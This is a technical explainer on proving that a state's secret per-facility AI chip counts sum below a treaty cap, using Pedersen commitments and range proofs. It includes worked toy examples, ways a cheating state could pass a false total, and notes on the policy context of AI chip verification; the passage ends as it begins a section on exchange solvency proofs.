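# Proving that a hidden total of AI chips stays under a cap: homomorphic commitments and range proofs

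## What has to be proved, and the tools the proof uses

A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number without revealing it. Some commitments are homomorphic, which means anyone can combine several of them into a commitment to the sum of the numbers inside without learning any of the numbers. A range proof is evidence that a committed number lies between two limits. With both tools, someone who holds a list of secret numbers can show that their total stays under a public limit. Cryptographers developed the combination mainly for digital payments that hide their amounts, but it could also serve a treaty on artificial intelligence. A state that has agreed to limit its AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, could prove that it keeps to the limit without disclosing how many chips are in any one place.

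### The claim

Take a cap K, the agreed maximum number of chips, which everyone knows. The declaring state, also called the prover, has m facilities. Facility i holds x_i chips, and this count is secret. A company or agency that runs one or more of the facilities is an operator and knows its own counts. The verifier is whoever checks the proof, for instance another state or an international inspectorate. The prover has to convince the verifier that

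x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m ≤ K.

It helps to rewrite this with one number, the headroom d, which is the cap minus the sum of all the counts. The state keeps to the cap exactly when d is not negative. An invented example with five facilities will serve throughout:

| | Chips | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| Facility 1 | 41,200 | the declaring state |
| Facility 2 | 18,750 | the declaring state |
| Facility 3 | 96,000 | the declaring state |
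| Facility 4 | 7,300 | the declaring state |
| Facility 5 | 22,500 | the declaring state |
| Total | 185,750 | the declaring state |
| Cap K | 200,000 | everyone |
| Headroom d | 14,250 | the declaring state |

After a successful check, the verifier knows that five hidden counts add up to at most 200,000. It does not learn the total, the headroom or any single count. It does learn that the list has five entries, because the number of commitments is visible, though a state could pad the list with commitments to zero.

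An alternative to a cryptographic proof is an accountant who sees everything and reports only the result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies, in which each company logs what it uses its computing power for and publishes a breakdown that a third-party auditor verifies. Companies under one legal system can probably find such an auditor. Two rival states would first have to agree on an auditor they both trust with the full list, and the cryptography removes that difficulty.

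A cap also needs a rule for what counts as one chip, because chips differ greatly in power. Reports on a US export rule of November 2026 gave its threshold in different chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* put it at the power of roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Before the rule came out, UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* relayed TechCrunch's forecast of a threshold equal to about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips. The figures agree if one of the advanced chips does the work of a little over two H100s. Dean and Larsen handle the mixture by converting everything to "H100-equivalents". A treaty could do the same and cap the converted units, since the mathematics works for any whole numbers. The example uses chips of a single kind.

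### Why the counts are worth hiding

Rivals who know how many chips a company has at a site can work out how large a training run it could carry out there and how far its purchases have come. A complete list of a state's sites and their chip counts would show spies and military planners which data centres matter most. People who design verification schemes take such worries into account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists as an advantage of having chips attest their location remotely that this might reveal only their general location. The paper also expects the monitoring of computing power to be politically difficult because of the access it requires.

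Outsiders can already estimate some of the hidden counts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They also put the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so anyone who learns a site's electricity load can roughly estimate its chip count. Facility 3 in the example, with 96,000 chips, would draw about 100 megawatts if its chips resemble H100s, and foreign analysts would surely have an estimate for it. Facility 4, with 7,300 chips, would draw less than 10 megawatts, and a satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed every facility of that size in its small sample. Hiding the counts therefore protects only the exact figure at large sites, but it protects more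 at small sites, where outsiders may not have even a rough estimate.

### Has anyone proposed such a cap?

No agreed cap on a country's total number of AI chips appears to be in force, and press reports from the autumn of 2026 describe no negotiation over one. The United States and China discussed other AI issues in November. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), they meant to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share ways of testing advanced systems ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's preferred term for AI). An emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet operational. After the summit, the US Treasury Secretary said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control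 of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement.

Export controls, such as the November rule, already limit the chips that one state lets others buy or rent. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also reports that US senators were considering proposals on chip tracking. None of these is a cap that the limited party has accepted, and the kind of proof described here needs a party that wants to show compliance.

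The political climate was also poor. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Trump had rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models, and that the executive who made the proposal conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might not be achievable. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quoted David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, as saying of commitments by China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A proof could answer only the second half of that objection, and only in part. It can show whether the declared numbers add up to less than the cap, but inspectors would have to check whether those numbers are true.

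Researchers have gone further than governments, but none of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared sets a ceiling on the number of chips a country may hold. Four set numerical thresholds for the amount of computation in a training run or the processing speed of the hardware. Two include caps on chip production, which would restrict new chips but not the existing stock. Seven include a registry of chip locations.

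That registry is the usual first step. Scher and Thiergart would first find the chips, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep monitoring them. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow and because distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise puts declarations before verification, and its framework depends on accounting for all large-scale use of AI computing power. A proof about a total would add to either scheme when a state has the numbers but hesitates to hand them over. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) names "proof-based" verification as one of three complementary approaches for the two countries, alongside oversight and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms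 it discusses vary in maturity.

No published protocol or trial seems to apply homomorphic commitments and range proofs to chip counts, though the cryptography itself is mature. Anyone building such a scheme would have to assemble it from parts developed in other fields, mainly confidential cryptocurrency payments, but also solvency proofs for exchanges and research on warhead declarations.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

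The parts all rest on one kind of arithmetic. To calculate modulo 607, do the sum as usual, divide by 607 and keep only the remainder. So 64 × 64 = 4,096, which is 6 × 607 + 454, and modulo 607 the answer is 454. Multiply by 64 again and the remainder is 527. The successive powers of 64 begin

64, 454, 527, 343, 100, 330, 482, 498, 308, 288, …

and show no visible order. The 101st power is 1, after which the sequence repeats. These 101 different numbers form a group: multiply any two of them modulo 607 and the result is again one of the 101, and each has a partner with which it multiplies to 1. The size of a group is its order, q. Here q = 101, a prime.

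This is the toy group for the calculations that a reader can check by hand, which use two of its members, g = 64 and h = 122. By Fermat's little theorem, any number from 1 to 606 raised to the power 606 gives 1 modulo the prime 607. Since 606 = 6 × 101, the sixth power of any such number gives 1 when raised to the power 101, and so belongs to the group. Both g and h are sixth powers modulo 607, because 64 is 2^6 and 122 is the remainder when 3^6 = 729 is divided by 607.

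Everything that follows relies on two facts about exponents. First, multiplying powers adds their exponents. For example, the second and third powers of 64 are 454 and 527, and their product, 239,258, leaves the remainder 100, which is the fifth power. Second, exponents work modulo q, because the powers repeat every 101 steps. So 64^104 equals 64^3, and an exponent of −5 has the same effect as 96. Cryptographers want q to be prime so that they can also divide exponents by anything except zero.

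Computing a power from its exponent is easy even when the numbers are enormous, because repeated squaring takes few steps. Finding the exponent from the power is also easy in the toy group, where listing the powers of 64 in order shows that 330 is the sixth and 122 is the 78th. Such an exponent is called a discrete logarithm, and the discrete logarithm assumption is that in a well-chosen large group nobody can find it in any feasible time. Real systems use groups with about 2^256 members, usually built from points on an elliptic curve. The best known general methods need around the square root of that, 2^128 steps, which is infeasible. Nobody has proved the assumption, but decades of attempts to find a fast method have failed. A large enough quantum computer would break it.

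### Commitments

In a commitment scheme, the prover first publishes a value computed from the secret number. The prover may later open it by revealing the number and any other inputs, so that anyone can recompute the value and compare. The scheme is binding if the prover cannot open the same value to a different number. It is hiding if nobody can learn the number from the published value before it is opened.

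Suppose facility 4 published g^7300 as a commitment to its count of 7,300 chips. The value would be binding, because each exponent below q gives a different power, so the operator could never claim another count. It would not be hiding, however large the group, because the discrete logarithm assumption does not protect an exponent that people can guess. A chip count under this cap is one of only 200,001 numbers, from 0 to 200,000, and a laptop can compute all the corresponding powers in moments and look for the match.

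The remedy is to mix in a second secret, a random blinding factor r_i chosen from 0 to q − 1. The published value is then the Pedersen commitment V_i = g^(x_i) · h^(r_i), which is also homomorphic because multiplying commitments adds their exponents.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and soundness

A commitment by itself proves nothing about the number inside. To prove anything about it, the prover needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest example is the Schnorr protocol. Suppose the prover knows that 330 = 64^6 and wants to prove that it knows the exponent without revealing the 6.

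1. The prover picks a random number, say 10, and sends 64^10 = 288.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge between 0 and 100, say 3.
3. The prover sends the random number plus the challenge times the secret, modulo 101: 10 + 3 × 6 = 28.
4. The verifier checks that 64^28 equals 288 × 330^3. Both come to 369 modulo 607, and the verifier accepts.

The proof is convincing because anyone who can answer two different challenges after the same first message can compute the exponent. Suppose the prover, having sent 288 and answered the challenge 3 with 28, could also answer the challenge 5 with 10 + 5 × 6 = 40. From the two answers anyone can compute (40 − 28) / (5 − 3) = 6, which is the secret. A cheat who doesn't know the exponent can therefore prepare for at most one challenge. The verifier picks that challenge with probability 1/101 in the toy group, where q = 101, and about 1 in 2^256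 in a group of real size. Soundness is the property that a false statement, here a false claim to know the exponent, passes only with negligible probability. The toy group is too small to provide it and is useful only for illustration.

The exchange is also zero-knowledge, provided the verifier picks challenges at random, because a verifier can produce a valid record of it without the prover. The verifier first chooses a challenge and an answer, say 4 and 33, and then calculates the first message that fits, which is 64^33 divided by 330^4, or 308. The record (308, 4, 33) passes the check, although the verifier did not know the secret 6. Records made this way look exactly like genuine ones, so the verifier learns nothing from a genuine record that it could not have produced alone. The live exchange is still convincing because the prover has to send the first message before seeing the challenge.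 Two states can avoid a live exchange by using the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check later.

### What a range proof claims

A range proof is a zero-knowledge proof that the prover can open a given commitment to a number between 0 and 2^n − 1, where n, the bit length, is public. With n = 5, for example, the range is 0 to 31.

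The cap needs a range proof because exponents wrap around. Suppose a state in the toy group exceeds its cap by 5. Its headroom is −5, which equals 96 in the exponent, so a commitment to −5 is also a commitment to 96 and doesn't reveal the excess. But the state cannot prove that its headroom lies between 0 and 31, because 96 is outside that range. In a group of realistic size, −5 becomes a number of about 77 digits, which no practical range would include. For the five facilities, the honest state would prove that its headroom lies between 0 and, say, 2^18 − 1 = 262,143. The verifier would accept this without learning that the headroom is 14,250.

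Each operator commits to the chip count at each of its facilities. Anyone can multiply these commitments together and divide g^K by the product to get the headroom commitment D. The declaring state attaches range proofs. If competing companies run the facilities, they must produce these proofs without showing each other their counts. When chips are added, moved or retired, the state updates its commitments and proves the claim again in a new declaration round. Inspectors have to check that the committed counts match the chips in actual buildings, and the verifier has to check everything the state submits.

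## Committing to each facility's count and adding the commitments

The Pedersen commitment has two bases, g and h, and two exponents because simpler ways to commit to a chip count fail.

A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows how to run it backwards. If facility 4 published the hash of its count, 7,300, an analyst could still find the count by trying candidates, as with the unblinded power g^7300. Two facilities with equal counts would also publish equal hashes, and a facility that had bought nothing since the last round would publish the same hash again. Maxwell's *Confidential Transactions*, which describes a system for hiding the amounts in Bitcoin-like payments, explains the remedy, which is to hash the number together with a random blinding factor. This hides the count and binds the facility to it, but nobody can combine the hashes of 41,200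 and 18,750 to get a hash of their total, 59,950.

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, but the analyst can guess those exponents too, without needing the cap to narrow the search. According to a technical note by Solana, a blockchain platform, someone with large enough precomputed tables can find a 32-bit exponent (any number up to about 4.3 billion) in less than a second.

The blinding factor needs its own base, h, and nobody may know which power of g equals h. One attempt in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare instead adds the blinding factor to the count and publishes g^(x+r). This hides the count, and the results still add, but it doesn't bind the facility to its count. In the toy group, a facility with 12 chips and blinding factor 5 would publish g^17, and could later claim 2 chips and blinding factor 15.

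### Why the commitment hides and binds

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) described the commitment V_i = g^(x_i) · h^(r_i), which most range proofs now use. In a toy example modulo 607, with g = 64 and h = 122, a facility with x_i = 7 chips and the blinding factor r_i = 33 computes 64^7 = 482 and 122^33 = 115. It multiplies them to get 55,430, which reduces to 193, and publishes 193 as its commitment.

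V carries no information about the count x. As r runs from 0 to q − 1, h^r takes the value of every member of the group once, and multiplying these values by g^x only rearranges them. A random r therefore makes V equally likely to be any member of the group, whatever the count. Cryptographers call this property perfect hiding because it holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

The toy group is small enough to show the effect. Another facility has 12 chips and the blinding factor 5, and publishes 242. The analyst can list every power of g and h, but the value 242 fits every count from 0 to 100, each with its own blinding factor. Some examples:

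| Count | Blinding factor | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 242 |
| 2 | 88 | 242 |
| 12 | 5 | 242 |
| 50 | 33 | 242 |

Guessing no longer helps, since every guess is consistent with the published value.

The table also shows what could go wrong. If the facility can find the second line, it can open 242 as 2 chips. What prevents this in a large group is the difficulty of discrete logarithms. Suppose a facility could open one commitment both as (x, r) and as (x′, r′). Then

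g^x · h^r = g^(x′) · h^(r′), and therefore g^(x − x′) = h^(r′ − r).

So h = g^a, where a = (x − x′)/(r′ − r) modulo q. Anyone who finds two openings of the same commitment can therefore compute the discrete logarithm of h to base g. The openings (12, 5) and (2, 88) give a = 10/83, which is 78 modulo 101 because 83 × 78 = 6,474 leaves remainder 10 when divided by 101. Listing the powers of 64 gave the same exponent.

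Conversely, someone who knows a and one opening can open the commitment to any count x′ by using the blinding factor r′ = r + (x − x′)/a. In the toy group, dividing by 78 is the same as multiplying by 79, because 78 × 79 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101. For x′ = 2, this gives 5 + 10 × 79 = 795, which leaves remainder 88, so r′ = 88. In a real treaty, a state that knew a could own 300,000 chips, open its headroom commitment to 14,250 and make a range proof about that number, and the verifier could not detect the deception.

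*Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) points out that no commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If the published value fits every count, a cheat with unlimited computing power can always open it to a second count. For cryptocurrencies, the paper ranks binding above hiding, because a thief who breaks binding can create coins unnoticed. A state that declares its chips may well rank hiding first, because rivals will keep its commitments on file for decades. If the commitments are perfectly hiding, no future computer can extract the counts from them, not even a quantum computer that could break the binding of new ones.

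### Deriving g and h from a public seed

A programmer can easily generate h the wrong way, by picking a random exponent a and computing h = g^a. This gives a random member of the group, but whoever ran the program may have kept a.

*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) reports this mistake in an internet voting system that the company Scytl built for Swiss Post. Servers in the system shuffled the encrypted votes, and each had to prove that it had altered none of them. Each server also generated its own bases for the commitments in that proof, by raising a generator to random exponents. The researchers constructed proofs that passed verification even though votes had been changed. Scytl's formal proof of the system's security had assumed that the shuffle was sound. The researchers found the flaw consistent with an honest mistake and saw no evidence of intent. *How not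 to prove your election outcome*, a longer paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, reports that because of this and other flaws the Swiss used no version of the system in their votes of May and October 2019. It also reviews other vote-shuffling software and finds that unverifiable parameters are fairly widespread.

The verifier can't tell from the value of h alone whether someone knows its exponent, the power to which 64 must be raised to give h in the toy group. One person may compute 3^6 modulo 607 and get 122, while another may choose the exponent 78, compute 64^78 modulo 607 and also get 122. Only the second has a secret to misuse, at least in a group too large for anyone to find the exponent by listing powers. The verifier therefore needs to see how h was calculated, to check that nobody chose its exponent.

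Swiss Post and Scytl switched to a procedure from the US federal standard FIPS 186-4. It hashes a public seed and raises the result to the power (p − 1)/q, where p is the modulus. Raising any number to that power gives a member of the group. The toy group's h = 3^6 uses the same method, with 3 in place of the hash.

Groups of points on an elliptic curve need a different last step. *RFC 9380*, by Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues, specifies several algorithms that turn any text into a point on a curve. Poelstra and Wuille (2016) used a simpler method in their code for Bitcoin's curve. They hashed the first base with SHA-256 and used the result, which happens to be a valid point, as the second base. They describe the derivation in a comment so that others can repeat it.

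A treaty could use one of its own sentences as the seed, followed by "g" for the first base and "h" for the second. Engineers in each state would write their own program to hash the two texts and map the hashes to the curve, then compare results with each other. Even one extra space in the sentence would give an unrelated point, so the comparison would reveal any difference between the two versions. Neither state has to trust the other's software, and a third state can repeat the calculation years later. The range proofs need many more bases, which the states can derive by adding a running number to the end of the same sentence. This is a transparent setup because anyone can recompute the public parameters from a public seed, and there is no secret that somebody could misuse. The states also have to agree on the group itself, and Lewis and colleagues recommend generating p and q by the published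 standard too.

Pedersen suggested that a trusted centre choose g and h, or that the participants choose them with a coin-flipping protocol. Rival states have no such centre. Coin flipping would satisfy the two states that took part, but any other state would have to trust that they hadn't colluded. The verifier could also choose h alone, because hiding doesn't depend on a being secret. That works as long as one state declares and another checks. If both states accept a cap and use the same bases, the one that chose h could use a to cheat in its own declaration.

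### The product rule and the headroom commitment

Multiply two commitments and collect the powers of each base:

V_1 · V_2 = g^(x_1 + x_2) · h^(r_1 + r_2).

The product of two facilities' Pedersen commitments is itself a Pedersen commitment to the sum of their counts, and its blinding factor is the sum of their blinding factors. The same holds for any number of facilities, so the product of all m commitments is a commitment to the state's total.

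The cap enters as g^K, which anyone can compute. It is a commitment to K with the blinding factor 0. Maxwell treats transaction fees in the same way, since everyone on the network may know them. Dividing by the product of the commitments gives the headroom commitment:

D = g^K / (V_1 · V_2 · … · V_m) = g^(K − x_1 − … − x_m) · h^(−r_1 − … − r_m).

The exponent of g is the headroom d. *SoK*, a survey of range proofs by Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024), uses the same step to turn a proof that a number is not negative into a proof that it stays below a limit.

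Take three toy facilities with 12, 7 and 20 chips and a cap of 50. Their blinding factors are 5, 33 and 18.

| | Number inside | Blinding factor | Value modulo 607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility 1 | 12 | 5 | 242 |
| Facility 2 | 7 | 33 | 193 |
| Facility 3 | 20 | 18 | 288 |
| Product of the three | 39 | 56 | 208 |
| Cap, g^50 | 50 | 0 | 76 |
| Headroom commitment D | 11 | 45 | 549 |

The verifier sees the last column and knows the cap. It multiplies 242 by 193 and keeps the remainder, 574, then multiplies that by 288 and keeps the remainder, 208. To divide by 208, it multiplies by 143, because 208 × 143 = 29,744 leaves the remainder 1. So D is the remainder of 76 × 143 = 10,868, which is 549. The state, which knows the secrets, can confirm that 64^39 · 122^56 is 208 and 64^11 · 122^45 is 549. The last blinding factor is 45 because −56 equals 45 modulo 101.

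The state sends only the commitments for this calculation. A verifier should compute D itself and ignore any value the state offers, because a state free to choose D could commit to a large headroom unrelated to its facilities' counts. With D computed publicly, the state can change the headroom only by changing a facility's commitment. If the parties later raise the cap by 10,000, anyone can update D by multiplying it by g^10000. The state then makes a new range proof, but no facility has to commit again.

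In the realistic example, the state publishes five commitments, one for each facility, which take up 165 bytes at Maxwell's 33 bytes each. Every other government can compute D, which commits to 14,250 with a blinding factor of about 77 digits. Only the declaring state can calculate that blinding factor.

The same algebra works for chips of different power. Raising a commitment to a public weight w multiplies both the count and the blinding factor by w, a rule that Pedersen also derives. If the 7 chips at the second toy facility count double, the verifier squares 193 and gets 222, a commitment to 14 with the blinding factor 66. If each facility commits separately to its count of every chip model on an agreed list, including zero for models it lacks, the parties can later change the weights without new commitments. To handle fractional weights, they can express both the counts and the cap in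 a smaller unit, such as a tenth of a standard chip.

### Why the state doesn't simply open the product

A state could skip part of the cryptography by opening the product of its commitments. In the toy example, it would reveal 39 and 56, and the verifier would check that 64^39 · 122^56 equals 208. This would disclose the total but no individual facility's count. In the realistic example, rivals would learn that the state owns 185,750 chips and has room for 14,250 more under the cap. After a second round, they would also know its net purchases.

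Revealing only the sum of the blinding factors would also reveal the total. The verifier could divide the product of the commitments by 122^56 to get 64^39, then find the exponent 39 in a list of powers of 64.

Confidential payments avoid this difficulty because everyone knows in advance what the hidden amounts must add up to. A transaction's inputs minus its outputs and fee must equal zero, so the network can check the sum without learning anything new. A chip cap is an inequality, and the difference D between the cap and the total is secret, so checking the cap without revealing the total requires a range proof on D.

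### Making and keeping the blinding factors

Perfect hiding requires that r_i be random over the full range from 0 to q − 1. Suppose facility 4's software drew its blinding factors from only 2^32 possible values, which can happen when a program seeds its random number generator from a clock. An analyst could then take each count x from 0 to 200,000 and test whether V_4/g^x is one of the possible powers of h. A standard shortcut reduces this test to about 65,000 steps for each count, or 13 billion in all. An ordinary computer would finish within hours. Lewis and colleagues mention that weak random numbers affected Norway's internet voting system.

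An operator can draw each factor from a hardware generator and store it, or keep one master key and compute each factor from the key, the facility's name, the date and a serial number. A single key is easier to guard, but a thief who copies it can read every declaration the operator has made. Under either method, each commitment needs a fresh factor. If two commitments share one, anyone can divide them and guess the change in the count.

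The blinding factors must be kept as secret as the counts. Anyone who steals r_i can divide V_i by h^(r_i) to get g^(x_i), then find x_i in moments by guessing. If a factor is lost, the operator can no longer open V_i for an inspector, and the state can no longer make the range proof on D, since that proof uses the sum of all the blinding factors. Losing the factor for facility 4 would block the proof for the whole country until the facility committed again, and foreign inspectors would surely wonder whether the new commitment contained the old count.

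Backups reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft. Pedersen's paper describes a way around this, because he devised the commitment to split a secret among several holders who can each check their share. Suppose three government offices guard the opening (12, 5), and any two of them together can recover it.

1. The state picks two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and gives office j the pair (12 + 3j, 5 + 10j). The pairs are (15, 15), (18, 25) and (21, 35).
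2. It also gives all three offices the commitment g^3 · h^10 = 388.
3. Office 1 checks its pair by computing g^15 · h^15 = 418. This must equal the facility's commitment times the new one, and 242 × 388 does leave the remainder 418.
4. If the facility loses its records, offices 1 and 2 double the first pair and subtract the second. They get 2 × 15 − 18 = 12 and 2 × 15 − 25 = 5.

One office alone learns nothing about the count, however powerful its computers.

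In Maxwell's system, the sender of a payment can also hide the amount and the blinding factor inside the range proof, where a receiver who shares a secret with the sender can read them. Users can give auditors the key to this hidden message. If a treaty's range proof has room for such a message, a national audit office with the key could read its own operators' counts from the published declaration.

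### What to agree before the first commitment

If states declared their counts openly, a foreign analyst might notice an odd figure and ask how the facility had counted. Commitments hide the figures, so a misunderstanding about what to count can last until an inspector asks a state to open its commitment. The parties should agree on the definitions before anyone commits.

The treaty must first define which chips count. It needs a list of chip models with the weight given to each, and rules for chips that are in a warehouse, broken or kept as spares, and for chips that a domestic company owns in another country or rents to foreign customers. If spares count and an operator leaves them out in good faith, its declaration will be wrong, but the range proof will still pass.

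The second is the date, and preferably the hour. Suppose a lorry takes 2,500 chips from facility 3 to facility 4 overnight. If facility 3 counts after the lorry leaves and facility 4 counts before it arrives, the five counts add up to 183,250, although the state owns 185,750 chips. If facility 3 counts before the lorry leaves and facility 4 counts after it arrives, the total is 188,250. Counting at the same hour at every facility prevents the double count, but chips on the road still need a rule, for example that the sender counts them until the receiver signs for them.

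## How a false total could pass, and which ranges have to be proved

Once every facility has committed to its count, anyone can compute the headroom commitment D. Even if the state then proves that D contains a number between 0 and some modest limit, the true total could still exceed the cap, because a facility can commit to any remainder modulo q, and some of those remainders stand for negative numbers of chips.

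### A facility with minus ten chips

Suppose the cap in the toy group is 50 and a state has two facilities with 25 and 27 chips. It is 2 chips over, and a range proof on D would fail because −2 counts as 99. The state therefore declares a fictitious third facility and commits to −10 chips, or 91 modulo 101, for it.

| | Number inside | Blinding factor | Value modulo 607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility 1 | 25 | 60 | 342 |
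| Facility 2 | 27 | 11 | 552 |
| Invented facility | −10 (or 91) | 37 | 182 |
| Product of the three | 42 | 7 | 60 |
| Cap, g^50 | 50 | 0 | 76 |
| Headroom commitment D | 8 | 94 | 325 |

The verifier computes D = 325, and the state proves that D is a commitment to a number between 0 and 31. The proof is valid because 325 is a commitment to 8.

The trick also works in a large group. Suppose the state with 185,750 chips buys 60,000 more and exceeds its cap by 45,750. It adds a sixth facility with −50,000 chips, and the apparent total falls to 195,750, which is 4,250 below the cap.

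A cheating state could also understate the count at a real site, and no range proof would catch that. But understating facility 4 can hide at most the 7,300 chips there, and an inspector who counts them will find the difference. An invented site with a negative count can hide any number of chips, and inspectors could visit all five real data centres, open all five commitments and find nothing wrong. If the state has to prove that every count lies in a range starting at 0, a false entry can lower the total by no more than the number of chips at that site.

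Other systems that add up hidden numbers have the same weakness. Mysten Labs' *Zero-Knowledge Range Proofs* (2023) gives the simplest version for payments, in which a user spends nothing and pays herself two amounts, −1 coin and +1 coin. The amounts sum to zero, which matches what she spent, and she keeps the +1 coin. In an election with encrypted ballots, a voter could cast a negative vote for a candidate he dislikes.

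### When the sum cannot wrap around

Range proofs on the counts and on the headroom D are enough only if the ranges are small compared with q. To find the exact condition, suppose the verifier has accepted n-bit range proofs for all m counts and for D.

1. The prover can then open each V_i to a count x_i between 0 and 2^n − 1, and can open D to some number d in the same range.
2. The verifier computed D from the cap and the V_i, so D also contains K minus the sum of the counts, modulo q. Because the commitment is binding, that number must agree with d modulo q, which means that

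   x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m + d = K + t·q

   for some whole number t.
3. The left side is not negative, and K is smaller than q, so t cannot be −1 or less.
4. The left side has m + 1 terms and is at most (m + 1)(2^n − 1). If that is less than K + q, then t cannot be 1 or more.
5. So t = 0, and the counts add up to K − d, which is at most K.

The condition is therefore

(m + 1)(2^n − 1) < K + q.

If this condition fails, a state can cheat without using a negative count. It picks m + 1 numbers within the range that add up to K + q and commits to m of them as its counts. Its headroom then equals the remaining number.

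The toy group is small enough for this to happen. With a cap of 50 and q = 101, the right side is 151. Five-bit ranges allow numbers up to 31, so the left side is 4 × 31 = 124 for three facilities, which is safe, but it rises to 5 × 31 = 155 for four. If each of the four holds 31 chips, the state has 124, more than twice the cap. Its headroom is −74, which equals 27 modulo 101. Since 27 fits in five bits, all five range proofs pass. Totals from 51 to 119 would fail because their apparent headroom is between 32 and 100, which is too large, so the only totals over the cap that pass are 120 to 124.

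The ranges can have different lengths. If the headroom had to fit in four bits, the left side would be at most 4 × 31 + 15 = 139, and four facilities would be safe again. But an honest state with more than 15 chips to spare could no longer make the proof.

A group of realistic size easily meets the condition. One common choice has slightly more than 2^252 members, a 76-digit number. With 32-bit counts, the left side for the five facilities and the headroom is 6 × 4,294,967,295, or about 26 billion. The state would need roughly 2^220 facilities before the sum could wrap around. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* (2023) makes the same argument for payments, where proofs that each amount is at most 2^64 rule out overflow in a 256-bit group for any reasonable number of inputs and outputs. Weights for different chip models reduce the margin a little.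 A model with a weight of 1,000 contributes up to 1,000 times as much to the left side, which uses up about 10 of the 220 bits of margin.

The main danger in practice is that a range proof will be missing. A state might add a facility or a new chip model midyear, and the software might multiply the new commitment into the product without checking for its range proof. A single commitment without a proof is enough to let a false total pass, so the verifier should reject any declaration that contains one.

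### Choosing the bit length

The bit length has to cover every number that an honest state might need to prove. Facility 3, with 96,000 chips, needs 17 bits, which reach 131,071. The headroom needs 18 bits, because a state with no chips would have a headroom of 200,000. Software usually offers lengths of 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits. Since 16 bits reach only 65,535, the natural choice is 32.

In the range proofs of Bünz and colleagues, doubling the bit length of the range adds only 64 bytes to a proof, though the time to make and check it grows in proportion to the bit length. A longer range also doesn't weaken the result. Once the counts and the headroom are all known to be non-negative, none can exceed the cap, so a tighter upper limit adds nothing to the proof of compliance.

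A tighter limit can reveal information, though. The headroom in the example is 14,250, which fits in 14 bits because 2^14 is 16,384. A state that used a 14-bit proof to save time would reveal that its headroom is below 16,384, so it must own at least 183,617 chips. If it switched to 13 bits in the next round, rivals would learn that it now has at least 191,809. Similarly, a 13-bit proof for facility 4 would reveal that the site holds fewer than 8,192 chips.

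The treaty should therefore fix the bit length for every state, facility and round without looking at anyone's numbers. Even a fixed length can leak information if it is too short. With 17 bits for the headroom, a state with fewer than 68,929 chips could not make the proof, and its request for a longer range would reveal that its total was below that number. Using 32 bits avoids this problem and lets the parties raise the cap many times over without changing the proof.

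### Lower bounds and intervals

A treaty may need limits other than the cap. For example, it might exempt sites with at most 8,000 chips from routine visits. Suppose Facility 4 has 7,300 chips and the state wants the exemption without revealing the exact count. Anyone can compute g^8000 / V_4, which is a commitment to 700, and the state proves that the committed number is not negative. This is the same calculation that gave D, applied to a single site.

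To check a lower bound u, the verifier divides the commitment V to x by g^u, which gives a commitment to x − u. Christ and colleagues explain that to prove x lies between u and v, the prover makes one range proof for x − u and another for v − x. In the toy group, 242 is a commitment to 12 chips with blinding factor 5. Suppose the facility has to show that it holds between 10 and 15 chips.

- Dividing 242 by g^10 = 288 gives 376, a commitment to 2 with the same blinding factor, 5.
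- Dividing g^15 = 271 by 242 gives 420, a commitment to 3 with the blinding factor −5, or 96.

Two range proofs, one on 376 and one on 420, show that the count is in the interval. One proof is enough if the interval contains exactly 2^n numbers. For example, a four-bit proof on 376 alone would show that the facility has between 10 and 25 chips.

The same method can prove that a site's share of the total stays under a limit. Suppose no site may hold more than 60% of a state's chips. For facility 3, three times the total minus five times its count must then not be negative. The verifier raises the product of all the commitments to the power 3 and divides by V_3 raised to the power 5. This gives a commitment to 557,250 − 480,000 = 77,250, and the state proves its range as before. In each case the bounds should come from the treaty, since a state that picked its own interval would reveal roughly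 where its number lies.

### How cryptocurrency exchanges met the same problem

Bitcoin exchanges hold their customers' coins, and several have lost them. The best known, Mt. Gox, lost coins worth more than $450 million. In *Provisions*, Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015) designed a way for an exchange to prove that it can repay all its customers without revealing their balances, its total debts or its reserves.

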